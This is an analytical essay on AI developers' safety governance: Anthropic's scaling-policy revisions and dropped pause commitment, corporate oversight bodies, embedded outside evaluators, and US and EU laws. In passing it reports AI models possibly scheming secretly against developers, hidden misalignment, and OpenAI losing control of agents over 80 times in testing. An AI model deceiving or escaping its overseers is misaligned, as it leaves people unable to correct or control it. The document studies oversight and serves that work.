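2. It tests each new model for that capability.
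3. If a model has the capability, or might have it, the developer puts stated safeguards in place, such as filters that block dangerous answers.
4. Somebody decides whether the safeguards are good enough. If they aren't, the developer delays the model.

Each step requires judgement. Anthropic's threshold for the first step is that a model can "significantly help" such a person. Even a search engine helps a little, so somebody has to decide how much help is significant.

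Small changes in wording can also move a threshold. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) set the threshold for new kinds of weapon at damage "far beyond" that of catastrophes such as COVID-19. By July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) had lowered the threshold to damage comparable to COVID-19, but to meet it a model also had to be able to replace one of a few hundred world-leading specialists. The lower damage level covers more weapons, but the specialist condition may cover fewer models, so an outsider can't easily tell whether the threshold became stricter.

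In the second step, a model can fail a test because the testers didn't draw out its full ability. In a review of its first year under the policy, Anthropic (2026) admits that some of its tests lacked basic techniques, such as having the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. Passing a test may not prove much either. Anthropic's models pass most of the quick biology tests, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but these tests don't show that it is high. Anthropic (2026) explained when it announced version 3.0 that a large laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and that more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

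In October 2024 Anthropic responded to part of this problem by changing the burden of proof. It stopped relying on tests chosen in advance and required its staff to make a positive case that a model was well short of a threshold. This rule is safer when tests are ambiguous, but it gives the developer more freedom to choose its evidence. In February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but conceded that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

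The third step depends on what counts as a sufficient safeguard. Anthropic grouped its safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), and in May 2025 it activated ASL-3, which tightens security for model weights and uses programs to screen prompts and answers. The same month, it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that safeguards no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders. Previously, the standard had made an exception only for the most sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state. Anthropic called the revision minor, and it may have been, but a developer can evidently meet a requirement partly by changing it.

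In the last step, Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, decide whether the company has assessed the risk adequately and may go ahead. The chief executive also answers for lost revenue, so he still has conflicting priorities under a written threshold, but the threshold gives other people a standard to hold him to.

### The pause commitment, 2023 to 2025

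Under the original policy, Anthropic would pause development and deployment if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. It described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) always had an escape clause, a provision that lets a developer relax a commitment under stated conditions. Williams and Freund describe how it broadened in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the research organisation GovAI. In 2023 it covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor whose AI was about to cause a global catastrophe that Anthropic's own AI could help to stop. The second version, in October 2024, extended the clause, which was in a footnote, to cover any developer that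 had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic might then lower its own safeguards, and would press the US government to regulate.

| Version | In force from | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Pause if safeguards are not ready, except in an extreme emergency |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Broader escape clause, a threshold for AI research, and six months between tests instead of three |
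| 2.1 | March 2025 | A threshold for helping state weapons programmes; the AI research threshold split in two |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | Narrower ASL-3 security standard |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | No pause commitment; new safety roadmap and Risk Reports |
| 3.1 to 3.4 | April to July 2026 | Revised thresholds for AI research and new weapons; more say for the Long-Term Benefit Trust over outside reviews |

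Some of these revisions look like ordinary learning. The first version treated a model's ability to survive and copy itself without human help as a reason for stricter safeguards. In 2024 Anthropic decided that this ability, at the level it had first considered, didn't justify ASL-3, and made it a trigger for further tests instead. That decision may have been correct, but outsiders can't easily tell whether a company changed a rule because it had learned something or because it wanted an easier rule, since the published revision would look much the same either way.

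### Why Anthropic dropped the pause commitment

Anthropic justified version 3.0 mainly as a response to a collective-action problem, in which parties that each act sensibly alone can leave everyone worse off. The risk of catastrophe depends on every developer. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while the others carried on, those with the weakest protections "would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. It added that this had not yet happened.

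The argument is stronger against a long pause than a short one, because losing three years might end a company's safety research and losing six weeks wouldn't. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, had long pauses in mind. He wrote that Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching the highest thresholds within two years. He saw no way to protect models from state-backed thieves that soon without pausing, perhaps for years, or restricting the models so severely that the effect would be similar. Anthropic cited a report in which the research organisation RAND found that its own highest security level was "currently not possible". These reasons don't explain why the company couldn't have kept a promise to accept shorter delays.

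Another of Anthropic's reasons for revising the policy was honesty. If crossing a threshold would trigger a ruinous pause, staff have an incentive to conclude that no model has crossed it. Karnofsky thought the old policy was already distorting the company's risk assessments in this way.

Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The two differ most for AI that could automate AI research. For such AI, Anthropic recommends that every developer make a strong argument that neither teams backed by major states nor insiders, including the chief executive, can steal or misuse its models, and that the models have no dangerous goals. Anthropic itself plans to research stronger security, keep central records of all critical development work, systematically test its models' behaviour, and produce reports that an outsider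 reviews. It says it "cannot commit" to following the industry recommendations on its own.

Williams and Freund describe the revision as a change of starting point. Anthropic used to start from strong future safeguards and keep the right to weaken them if rivals did less. Now it starts from weaker future safeguards and will strengthen them if rivals do more or if it has a clear lead. Anthropic did not lower any safeguard already in use.

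### Goals that are "not hard commitments"

Anthropic now publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap with dated goals, meant to replace some of the pressure that the pause commitment had created. It describes these as public goals against which it will grade itself, "not hard commitments". It also promises to try not to weaken a goal merely because the company can't reach it.

Anthropic has met several of these goals. By April 2026 it had launched its planned security research projects and finished an internal report on data retention. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that in October the company completed a harder goal, almost three months early. It had built an automated system for finding ways around its models' filters and compared the results with those from its bug bounties, which pay outsiders to find such weaknesses.

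Anthropic had expressed only moderate confidence that it could meet this goal, so the goal doesn't look trivial. But Anthropic set the goal, built the system and judged the comparison. Starting a research project is also much easier than making models secure. A developer that misses a roadmap goal suffers some embarrassment, but under the old policy it was supposed to stop if it missed a requirement.

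Anthropic also publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering some internal models as well as public ones. The reports give its reasons for continuing, and it has promised to admit when its models pose serious risks, even if rivals' models are just as dangerous. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) bases its case about misaligned models on eight main claims. One is that severe hidden misalignment is "very unlikely", but two of the four arguments for that claim conclude only that it is "somewhat unlikely". Several modest arguments can together support a stronger conclusion if they are independent, but whether they are independent is also a matter of judgement.

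### Promises that depend on competitors

Appendix A of version 3.0 contains the closest thing left to a pause commitment. It covers three situations:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has, or will soon have, a highly capable model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon | To delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
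| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument | To match or exceed their overall risk reduction, delaying if necessary |
| A competitor has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

The table has no row for a close race in which at least one competitor is careless, so the appendix doesn't oblige Anthropic to delay anything in that situation. Yet Anthropic's collective-action argument is about this case, which is probably the most dangerous one. The second promise is also fragile, because a single competitor without a convincing safety argument releases Anthropic from it.

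Karnofsky accepted that this part of the policy signals intentions more than it solves the coordination problem. He didn't want Anthropic to promise a costly pause that depended on facts about rivals it couldn't check. Anthropic has since added that it "would strongly consider pausing" in cases the appendix doesn't cover. This wording leaves the company free to do the right thing but gives outsiders little specific commitment to hold it to.

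### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi writes that Anthropic broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. Some critics said that people had chosen careers partly because of the policy. One wrote that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company and that he should hold Anthropic to it. He had been asking them about a different promise, not to push AI capabilities forward, and they had offered the policy as the more explicit commitment. He argued that if the policy had always depended on what rivals did, Anthropic could have said so directly.

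Karnofsky disagreed with much of this. He had helped develop the idea of such policies in 2023, before he joined Anthropic, and he listed three goals for them:

- to make developers work urgently on safeguards
- to try out practices that regulators could later require
- to build agreement about the risks

Karnofsky said that a long voluntary pause was never a main goal and that he had written about escape clauses from the start. He expected the first version of a new kind of policy to change dramatically. He also said he had seen few specifics about who had promised what to whom. He works for Anthropic and is married to its president, so he is not a neutral witness, but he conceded that the original policy gave too strong an impression of a unilateral commitment.

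Both accounts can be true. The people who designed the policy may have seen it as a draft for regulators, while colleagues who joined later, or who explained it to friends, sincerely described it as binding. Brunsson found that organisations can produce this kind of inconsistency without anyone lying. The wording supports the critics' account, because few readers would expect a "public commitment" to depend on a footnote. Williams and Freund add that Anthropic failed to correct the impression that the pause was binding. Recruitment material or internal messages from 2023 and 2024 could show whether managers encouraged that impression.

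Anthropic's safety policy was never a commitment in the stronger sense economists use, because the company's board can change it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. A revision can take effect on the day the company publishes it, so a weaker rule can apply to a model already in training or even ready for release.

Williams and Freund were at first rather negative about version 3.0 but became more positive. They had already thought a pause unlikely, and they preferred that Anthropic state its limits honestly than make a promise it wouldn't keep. They still think that dropping the promise makes Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies may weaken their own frameworks without offering anything in return. They suggest that Anthropic could have promised minimum staffing or spending for its roadmap goals, which would have cost little and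 been harder to reinterpret later than a promise to make "a strong argument".

### A threshold crossed in November 2026

Under Anthropic's new policy, the threshold for automated research includes a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, defined as twice the normal rate, or two years of progress in one, where automation is plausibly a substantial cause. In Anthropic's illustration, developers normally triple both their computing power and the efficiency with which they use it each year, so their effective computing power grows 9-fold. At twice the rate, it would grow 9², or 81-fold.

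METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, studied Anthropic's internal data. Thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's central estimate that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The plausible range was 1.3 to 3 times as fast, which on Anthropic's illustrative figures means 17-fold to 729-fold growth a year. Because the threshold falls in the middle of such a wide range, someone still has to judge whether Anthropic has reached it.

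METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but added that the models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold by then. Five days later Anthropic told the US financial regulator that it had met its threshold for faster AI progress. In an earlier filing it had said only that it might do so imminently. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that Anthropic based this on what it expected from future models and its overall progress. The day before it told the regulator, Anthropic had published an assessment that its newest released model had not met the threshold. Zinner considers the two statements compatible, because one is about a single model and the other about the company's research as a whole.

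Karnofsky had predicted that a company would find it easier to be honest about a threshold that didn't force it to stop, and this episode fits his prediction. But Anthropic had other reasons to be frank. METR had just published its review, and a company that is selling shares can face legal claims if it misleads investors. The admission also committed Anthropic to less than it would have a year earlier. Under version 2.2, Anthropic would probably have had to strengthen its security greatly, pause or invoke the escape clause. Under the new policy, it had to carry out its own planned measures. On the eve of its share listing, it announced that it had activated part of the policy, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a Swedish summary of a Financial Times report.

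The promise to delay while in the lead probably didn't apply. It applies only if there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model, and Google's and OpenAI's best models scored within a few points of Anthropic's on a leading index that autumn. That index doesn't measure how well a model automates research, which is the more relevant ability, so Anthropic could have had a larger lead there, but a contested lead wouldn't meet the requirement for clear evidence.

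Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act together. The most visible response to this crossing came from the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, which published a statement condemning Anthropic for racing towards AI that can build itself. The statement's signatories included a co-founder of xAI.

### Escape clauses at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

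Before Anthropic rewrote its policy, other developers had already reserved the right to respond to careless rivals. When OpenAI updated its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, it said it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risk had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

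Google DeepMind was less specific in its Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025, writing that its adoption of the protocols "may depend on" whether other developers adopted similar ones. It set out no equivalent procedure for announcing that it had relaxed a safeguard. Both companies have changed their safety rules since then, so the terms may now differ.

OpenAI's conditions make its clause easier to monitor, because relaxing a safeguard in secret would break the company's own rule. The test of overall risk is weaker than it looks if several developers apply it separately. Suppose a careless release has raised the chance of a catastrophe to 10%, and each developer that then relaxes its safeguards adds half a percentage point. Each could sincerely judge its own addition too small to matter, but four of them together would add two points.

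### Whether companies have kept their promises

In 2023 leading AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including to test models before release, protect model weights and report what their systems can do. Sixteen companies had signed up by the following year. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang and colleagues turned these commitments into a detailed rubric and gave companies credit for publicly disclosed conduct.

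OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, and the average was a little over half. Companies scored lowest on the security of model weights, where they averaged 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero. A zero means that the researchers found no qualifying public evidence. A company that scored zero may still protect its weights, and may have good reasons to keep its security measures secret.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, companies including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI promised to publish safety frameworks, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they couldn't keep its risks below their thresholds. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's framework no longer contains an unconditional promise of that kind.

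Twelve companies had published frameworks by December 2025, when Lily Stelling and colleagues assessed them against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that combined the best practices from all twelve would have scored 52%, so companies could have made up much of their shortfall by copying competitors. Almost no company gave a numerical limit on the risk it would tolerate or specified which capabilities would make it pause development.

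Wang and colleagues scored companies on evidence of what they did, while Stelling and colleagues scored them on what they wrote down. A developer could do well on the second measure through decoupling, by publishing an excellent framework and then ignoring it. A careful developer that wrote little would do badly on both measures.

### What public evidence leaves out

Companies that look for their own failures and publish them can also appear worse than companies that don't. Anthropic's review of its first year under its safety policy found that it had finished one round of tests three days late, and that in one area it hadn't designed its tests to provide the safety margin the policy called for. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. Outsiders know about the lapses only because Anthropic chose to disclose them, and a developer that never reviewed its compliance would have had nothing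 to report.

The most relevant evidence may also concern models the public can't use. thezvi notes that someone looking only at Anthropic's released models could argue that progress had not sped up, apart from one jump. The acceleration became clear when METR included internal models.

Even METR's work is hard for others to check. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, acknowledged that the company had redacted a lot from the research, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He defended the redactions by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. The second reason is a real safety concern, but readers can't tell how much each reason contributed to the redactions. METR did negotiate the right to reveal whether its findings depended on redacted material.

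Anthropic also commissions an outside review of its compliance about once a year. The review covers only whether the company followed its main procedures, so a reviewer could confirm that the right people approved a Risk Report on time without considering whether they should have.

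## Boards, outside evaluators and law

An outside reviewer who finds a problem at an AI developer can usually only report it. What happens next depends on who has power over the company. To compare boards, evaluators and regulators, it helps to ask whether they can stop a model, what they can see, who appoints and removes them, and what happens if the company ignores them. By these criteria, NASA's safety staff were in a weak position before the loss of *Columbia*.

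### OpenAI's foundation and its safety committee

OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and in October 2025 it finished reorganising into two bodies. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, controls OpenAI Group, which builds and sells the models. OpenAI Group is a public benefit corporation (PBC), a company whose directors must balance shareholders' profits against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. The Foundation held only about 26% of OpenAI Group's shares at the time, but it has a special right to appoint and remove all of the company's directors.

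The attorneys general of California and Delaware had a say in OpenAI's plan because they supervise charities. In September 2025 they wrote to its board that the plan was "subject to review", as Mondaq's *Too Much Chatter?* reported. They let it go ahead after OpenAI accepted conditions. Under one condition, the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can order OpenAI Group to reduce a risk and can halt a release even if the company's own safety framework would allow it. Another requires OpenAI Group's directors to consider only the mission, not profit, when deciding on safety and security.

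On paper the committee has a veto, which OpenAI's Superalignment team never had. Its weakness is its membership. The Foundation's directors choose their own successors, and when the new structure took effect, all of them except Zico Kolter, the Carnegie Mellon University professor who chaired the safety committee, also sat on OpenAI Group's board. Most committee members were therefore responsible for the company's revenue as Group directors but had to disregard it when serving on the committee. OpenAI agreed that within a year at least two of the Foundation's directors would serve only the Foundation.

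The committee also depends on OpenAI's staff for information, and the directors who dismissed Altman in 2023 complained about the same dependence. If managers ignored a veto, the Foundation could replace the company's directors, and the two states could try to enforce their conditions in court. The new structure gives the committee clearer legal authority but doesn't protect it from the threat of mass resignations that brought Altman back.

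### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation (PBC). *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains why the company thought this wasn't enough. The PBC form allows directors to put the public interest ahead of profit, but it doesn't make them answer to the public. Delaware law lets only shareholders with a large enough stake sue directors over how they balance the two, so a person harmed by a model can't sue on those grounds.

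To address this conflict, Anthropic created a trust in 2023 whose members have no financial stake in the company. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes how the trustees received a special class of stock (Class T) that let them elect a growing number of directors. They now elect four of the seven.

The trust can't directly stop the release of a model. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that, under Anthropic's prospectus, the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. They also can't dismiss the chief executive directly (NDTV Profit, *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*). If the trustees believed that Amodei was about to release a dangerous model, they would have to persuade or replace the directors they had elected, and those directors would then have to overrule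 or dismiss him. The extra tests that delayed Claude 3.7 Sonnet took less than a week, so a release could easily happen before the trust had acted. The trust's power is better suited to dealing with a chief executive who neglects safety for years than to preventing one bad decision.

The trust is harder for managers to capture than OpenAI's Foundation was at the outset, because its trustees are a separate body from the company's board. But it lacks the direct veto over releases that OpenAI's safety committee has, so neither company has both advantages.

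### What the stock-market listing changed

*Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026), by the pseudonymous loops, described the board six weeks before Anthropic's shares began trading. Holders of common stock had elected Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela, the president. Outside investors with preferred stock had elected one director, and the trust had filled three of its four seats. The chief executive could break ties, so Dario Amodei would have had the deciding vote if the trust's three directors had opposed the other three. The trust would have a majority only if it filled its fourth seat.

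After the listing, one general vote elects the three directors whom the trust doesn't choose. The founders' special share carries 50.1% of that vote, so they control all three seats, including the one outside investors used to fill. The trust kept its four seats, though one of them needs further approval, according to Zinner (2026) in *Anthropic After the IPO*.

The prospectus also disclosed that existing trustees choose new ones by majority vote, for one-year terms that can be renewed without limit, and that one of the five places was vacant. The trustees must first notify the board's nominating committee. Most listed companies need independent directors on such a committee, but the trust's control of the board exempts Anthropic, which has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on the committee (KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*). She therefore hears in advance about new members of a body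 meant to oversee her brother's company. The notice doesn't give her a veto, but trustees who value good relations may listen to her.

thezvi interprets the prospectus to mean that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Employees vote on certain protected matters through a separate class of stock, and they hold those votes almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity. Staff who care about the mission might use their votes to defend the trust, but if the staff and founders agreed that the trustees were an obstacle, the trust might not survive. Thezvi also thinks that the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". The board has a safety and risk committee, but at the time of the filing its two members were Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Neither has worked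 as an AI researcher, so they need staff or outside experts to tell them whether a model is dangerous.

Public shareholders receive part of the profits and hold 49.9% of the general vote. Each founder has one vote on how to use the special share, and if they can't reach a majority, its votes generally follow those of the ordinary shareholders. Disagreement among the founders could therefore give investors more influence. Once most of the founders have gone and the special share expires, directors will serve staggered three-year terms, which would slow a hostile takeover.

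Seven companies, including Google, Nvidia and Broadcom, bought $26 billion of shares privately at the same time. Their shares carry no general vote, but suppliers' contracts set when Anthropic can draw some of its financing and what happens if it doesn't pay its rent. Zinner found no evidence that suppliers have used these contracts to pressure Anthropic. The contracts could matter more than votes if the company delayed a model for so long that it ran short of money. Such a shortage seems a long way off, since the company expected to keep about $117 billion from its share sales and had around $70 billion due over the following year.

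The listing also made it easier for shareholders to sue. Delaware law lets shareholders in a listed PBC sue over the balance between profit and public benefit if their shares are worth at least $2 million (about 22,500 shares at the 20 November closing price). Such a case could come from a fund that cares about safety or from one that thinks Anthropic gives up too much money. Anthropic prepared for the second kind by warning in its prospectus that it may delay or abandon opportunities at shareholders' expense.

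### Employee-like access, promised and delivered

For years, developers have let outsiders test their models. *Strengthening safety with external testing* says that OpenAI has supported outside evaluations of early models since GPT-4, and that the evaluations of GPT-5 covered deception and the ability to work for long periods without supervision. In September 2026 Amodei proposed that outsiders study the company as well as its models.

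He asked frontier developers to give embedded evaluators ongoing, "employee-like access". According to The Indian Express, the evaluators would verify that the company followed its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess how it trained its models. He committed Anthropic to this, and Altman promised that OpenAI would match it.

Amodei wrote in November that Anthropic had begun working with outside evaluators. METR, under contract to Anthropic, reviewed internal data and interviewed staff, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Five days after METR published a related review, Anthropic admitted to the US financial regulator that it had met its threshold for faster AI progress. METR had no power to make Anthropic do anything, so this is some evidence that a well-informed outsider can influence a company without a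 veto, though the timing doesn't show that the review caused the disclosure.

On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors. Mowshowitz set out the terms:

| Assessor | What it examines | Length and main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | A team of six for four months, with two public reports |
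| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than METR had proposed; the two have not settled the scope of a second assessment |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results about models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Mainly serves OpenAI's own researchers, but will publish some findings |

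The assessors have less access than an employee does. According to Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, none of them can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and only two of the four seem able to talk to staff at all. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) adds that Apollo can speak freely only to staff on an approved list. The assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches them. Mowshowitz's most serious complaint is that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which was the first task in Amodei's proposal.

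An approved list is a problem because managers can only choose people whose concerns they already know about. A list drawn up by the *Columbia* mission's managers might have left out some of the engineers who wanted pictures of the shuttle's wing. Embedded assessors are most useful when they learn something that the company's leaders don't know or would rather not discuss.

Evaluators with limited time may also underestimate the flaws they find. In 2025 CAISI, the US government's AI testing body, found two flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent and at first thought nobody could exploit them. After further analysis, it combined them with another kind of attack and succeeded about half the time, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). If CAISI had stopped earlier, it might have reported the flaws as harmless.

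The rules on what outside evaluators can publish have improved. METR and Redwood Research, another research organisation, each sent one person into OpenAI for a three-week pilot in July and August. OpenAI received their 61-page report, but the public got only a broad summary, and the evaluators could not disclose on their own what OpenAI had removed (CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*). Under the November terms, OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information but cannot request cuts just because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how any cuts affect its conclusions.

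Apollo can publish what it learns in conversations with OpenAI staff only if it confirms the information independently or OpenAI formally attests to it. Suppose an engineer says that a monitoring system was off for a week. If Apollo can't confirm this from logs or another source, and OpenAI refuses to attest to it, Apollo can say only that OpenAI declined an attestation and how this limits the findings. Readers would learn that something was missing but not what it was. OpenAI could reasonably defend the rule by saying that staff sometimes get things wrong, and that publishing unconfirmed remarks would make them less willing to talk.

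OpenAI says that embedded assessment has no established standards yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time. It also says assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work, described the access as deep and said it covers some of the most sensitive tools OpenAI's researchers use. Companies also worry that evaluators will take secrets to competitors. These are good reasons to start with a limited trial, but they don't explain why Altman promised more in September.

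Three safety researchers recently dismissed by OpenAI argue that the company is retreating from Altman's pledge. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for the evaluators who investigated the attack on Hugging Face. He called the pledge "an awkward overpromise". Another, Mikita Balesni, said that during his last week he saw outside auditors bargaining for small improvements in access, and he asked colleagues why this was necessary after the pledge. Losing their jobs may have biased the researchers, but their main complaint matches the terms that OpenAI and its assessors published. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI's stated grounds for the dismissals involved improperly sharing information with an outside safety collaborator. Whether or not the dismissals were justified, colleagues may now be more careful about what they tell an assessor.

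OpenAI invites its assessors, so it can also decline to renew the arrangement. METR needs the consent of both Anthropic and OpenAI to keep its access, which gives it a reason to avoid quarrels with either. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to bank examiners, who work alongside a bank's staff, but banks can't dismiss their examiners. Even examiners with legal powers can fail to use them. The Federal Reserve's own review of Silicon Valley Bank's collapse in March 2023 found that Fed supervisors had identified many of the bank's problems but had not made it fix them quickly enough.

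### Laws and a voluntary accord

California passed SB 53 in 2025. Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025) calls it the first US law to regulate developers of frontier models. The state's governor had vetoed a stricter bill a year earlier. The table compares the main laws with the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026.

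| Rule | In force | Main duties | Can an official stop a model? | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish and follow a safety framework; report serious incidents, usually within 15 days | No | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Similar, with incident reports within 72 hours | No | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeated violation |
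| EU rules for general-purpose AI | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 | Evaluate the most capable models, reduce their risks and report serious incidents | Yes, within the EU | 3% of the previous year's worldwide revenue, or €15 million if that is more |
| White House Accord | Signed September 2026 | Internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee | No | None |

California's SB 53 requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to write a safety framework and follow it, so breaking an if-then commitment in the framework can now be illegal. But the developer chooses the rules, and it can weaken one if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. The state can therefore punish a company more easily for breaking its own rules than for having weak ones. The law also requires large developers to send the state summaries of the catastrophic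 risks from using models internally, and it protects certain employees who report dangers. It doesn't require an independent audit, but Illinois has passed a law on outside audits.

The fines are small for the largest companies. A $1 million fine equals about eight minutes of Anthropic's revenue at its rate in the third quarter of 2026. The EU's limit is much higher, but it is based on the previous year's revenue, so it lags behind a fast-growing company's income. Anthropic's revenue in 2025 was $4.6 billion, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report quoted by thezvi, so the largest fine in 2026 would have been $138 million, or about eighteen hours of revenue at the later rate. Neither fine alone will persuade a company to delay a model for six weeks.

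The European Commission's other powers matter more than the fine. It can demand documents, examine a model and, if necessary, order a company to restrict the model or withdraw it from the EU market. A developer would lose far more by leaving that market than by paying the fine. But the Commission has had these powers only since August, and the rules apply mainly to models that companies place on the market. A developer might use a more capable model privately for months, for example to do AI research, before the rules applied to it.

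The White House Accord is voluntary. It may still have some effect, because a company that ignored it would embarrass a president who could retaliate. OpenAI cited the accord when it announced its four assessors, noting that it had agreed to independent assessments of its safety controls (ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*). Mowshowitz thinks the November agreements may well satisfy the accord, but noticed that OpenAI didn't mention Altman's stronger pledge. A common standard can lower expectations if companies treat it as a replacement for stronger promises they made individually.

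### California's case against OpenAI

The day OpenAI signed those agreements, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued it over the attack on Hugging Face under the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws (CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). He alleges that OpenAI misled the public by promising safety while it developed dangerous models without adequate safeguards. He wants a judge to order the company to change its practices and give up any profits from them (Broadband Breakfast's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026).

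If Bonta wins California's suit against OpenAI, a voluntary safety commitment could become expensive to break even where no AI law covers it. The state wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reported that OpenAI had told Bonta's office of more than 80 cases in which it lost control of agents during testing. If a court counted 80 violations by each of the two named defendants, the penalty would be only $400,000. If it instead counted a violation for every customer who had relied on a misleading statement, the total could reach billions of dollars. A court could also order OpenAI to change how it tests its models, which a fine cannot require.

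One of the two named defendants is the OpenAI Foundation, which is supposed to supervise the company. California helped design the Foundation's safety powers in 2025 and sued it a year later. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major laboratory faces, and pointed to its technical reports and stronger safeguards. The court has not ruled on any of the claims.

The case could also make companies promise less. A developer worried about deception claims can replace "we will" with "we aim to", as Anthropic did when it called its roadmap goals "not hard commitments". Enforcing existing promises works best alongside rules that stop companies from avoiding liability by promising nothing.

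### Three proposals for common limits

In late November 2026 leaders at both companies proposed limits for the whole industry. The first was Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who suggested on 22 November that developers agree not to cross certain capability levels until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*, he warned that AI could accelerate its own development as soon as 2027, but he did not specify the first limit or when it should apply.

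Pachocki would base the limits partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If a model gives probabilities p₁ to pₙ to the n pieces of text that actually come next, then:

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

A model that gives each correct piece of text a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4. A lower perplexity means better prediction, so a limit shared by developers would set a minimum perplexity for their models.

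Pachocki acknowledges that laboratories calculate perplexity differently. One reason is that they split text into pieces, called tokens, of different lengths. Suppose two models give the same passage an overall probability of one in 2⁶⁰. If one model splits the passage into 20 tokens and the other into 30, their perplexities are 8 and 4, although both predicted it equally well. Developers could solve this by measuring perplexity per letter instead of per token and testing every model on the same secret text. A harder problem is that reinforcement learning can make a model much better at tasks without making it better at predicting text. A developer could therefore stay within the limit and still build a more dangerous agent, which is probably why Pachocki wants other measurements too.

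Altman and Greg Brockman then proposed, on 30 November, flexible limits on how much smarter than people an AI may become. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), a company would have to show that it could handle the risks of the next tier of capability before moving up. The first test would be whether people can see and understand what a model is doing. Altman and Brockman did not specify what the government would do or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

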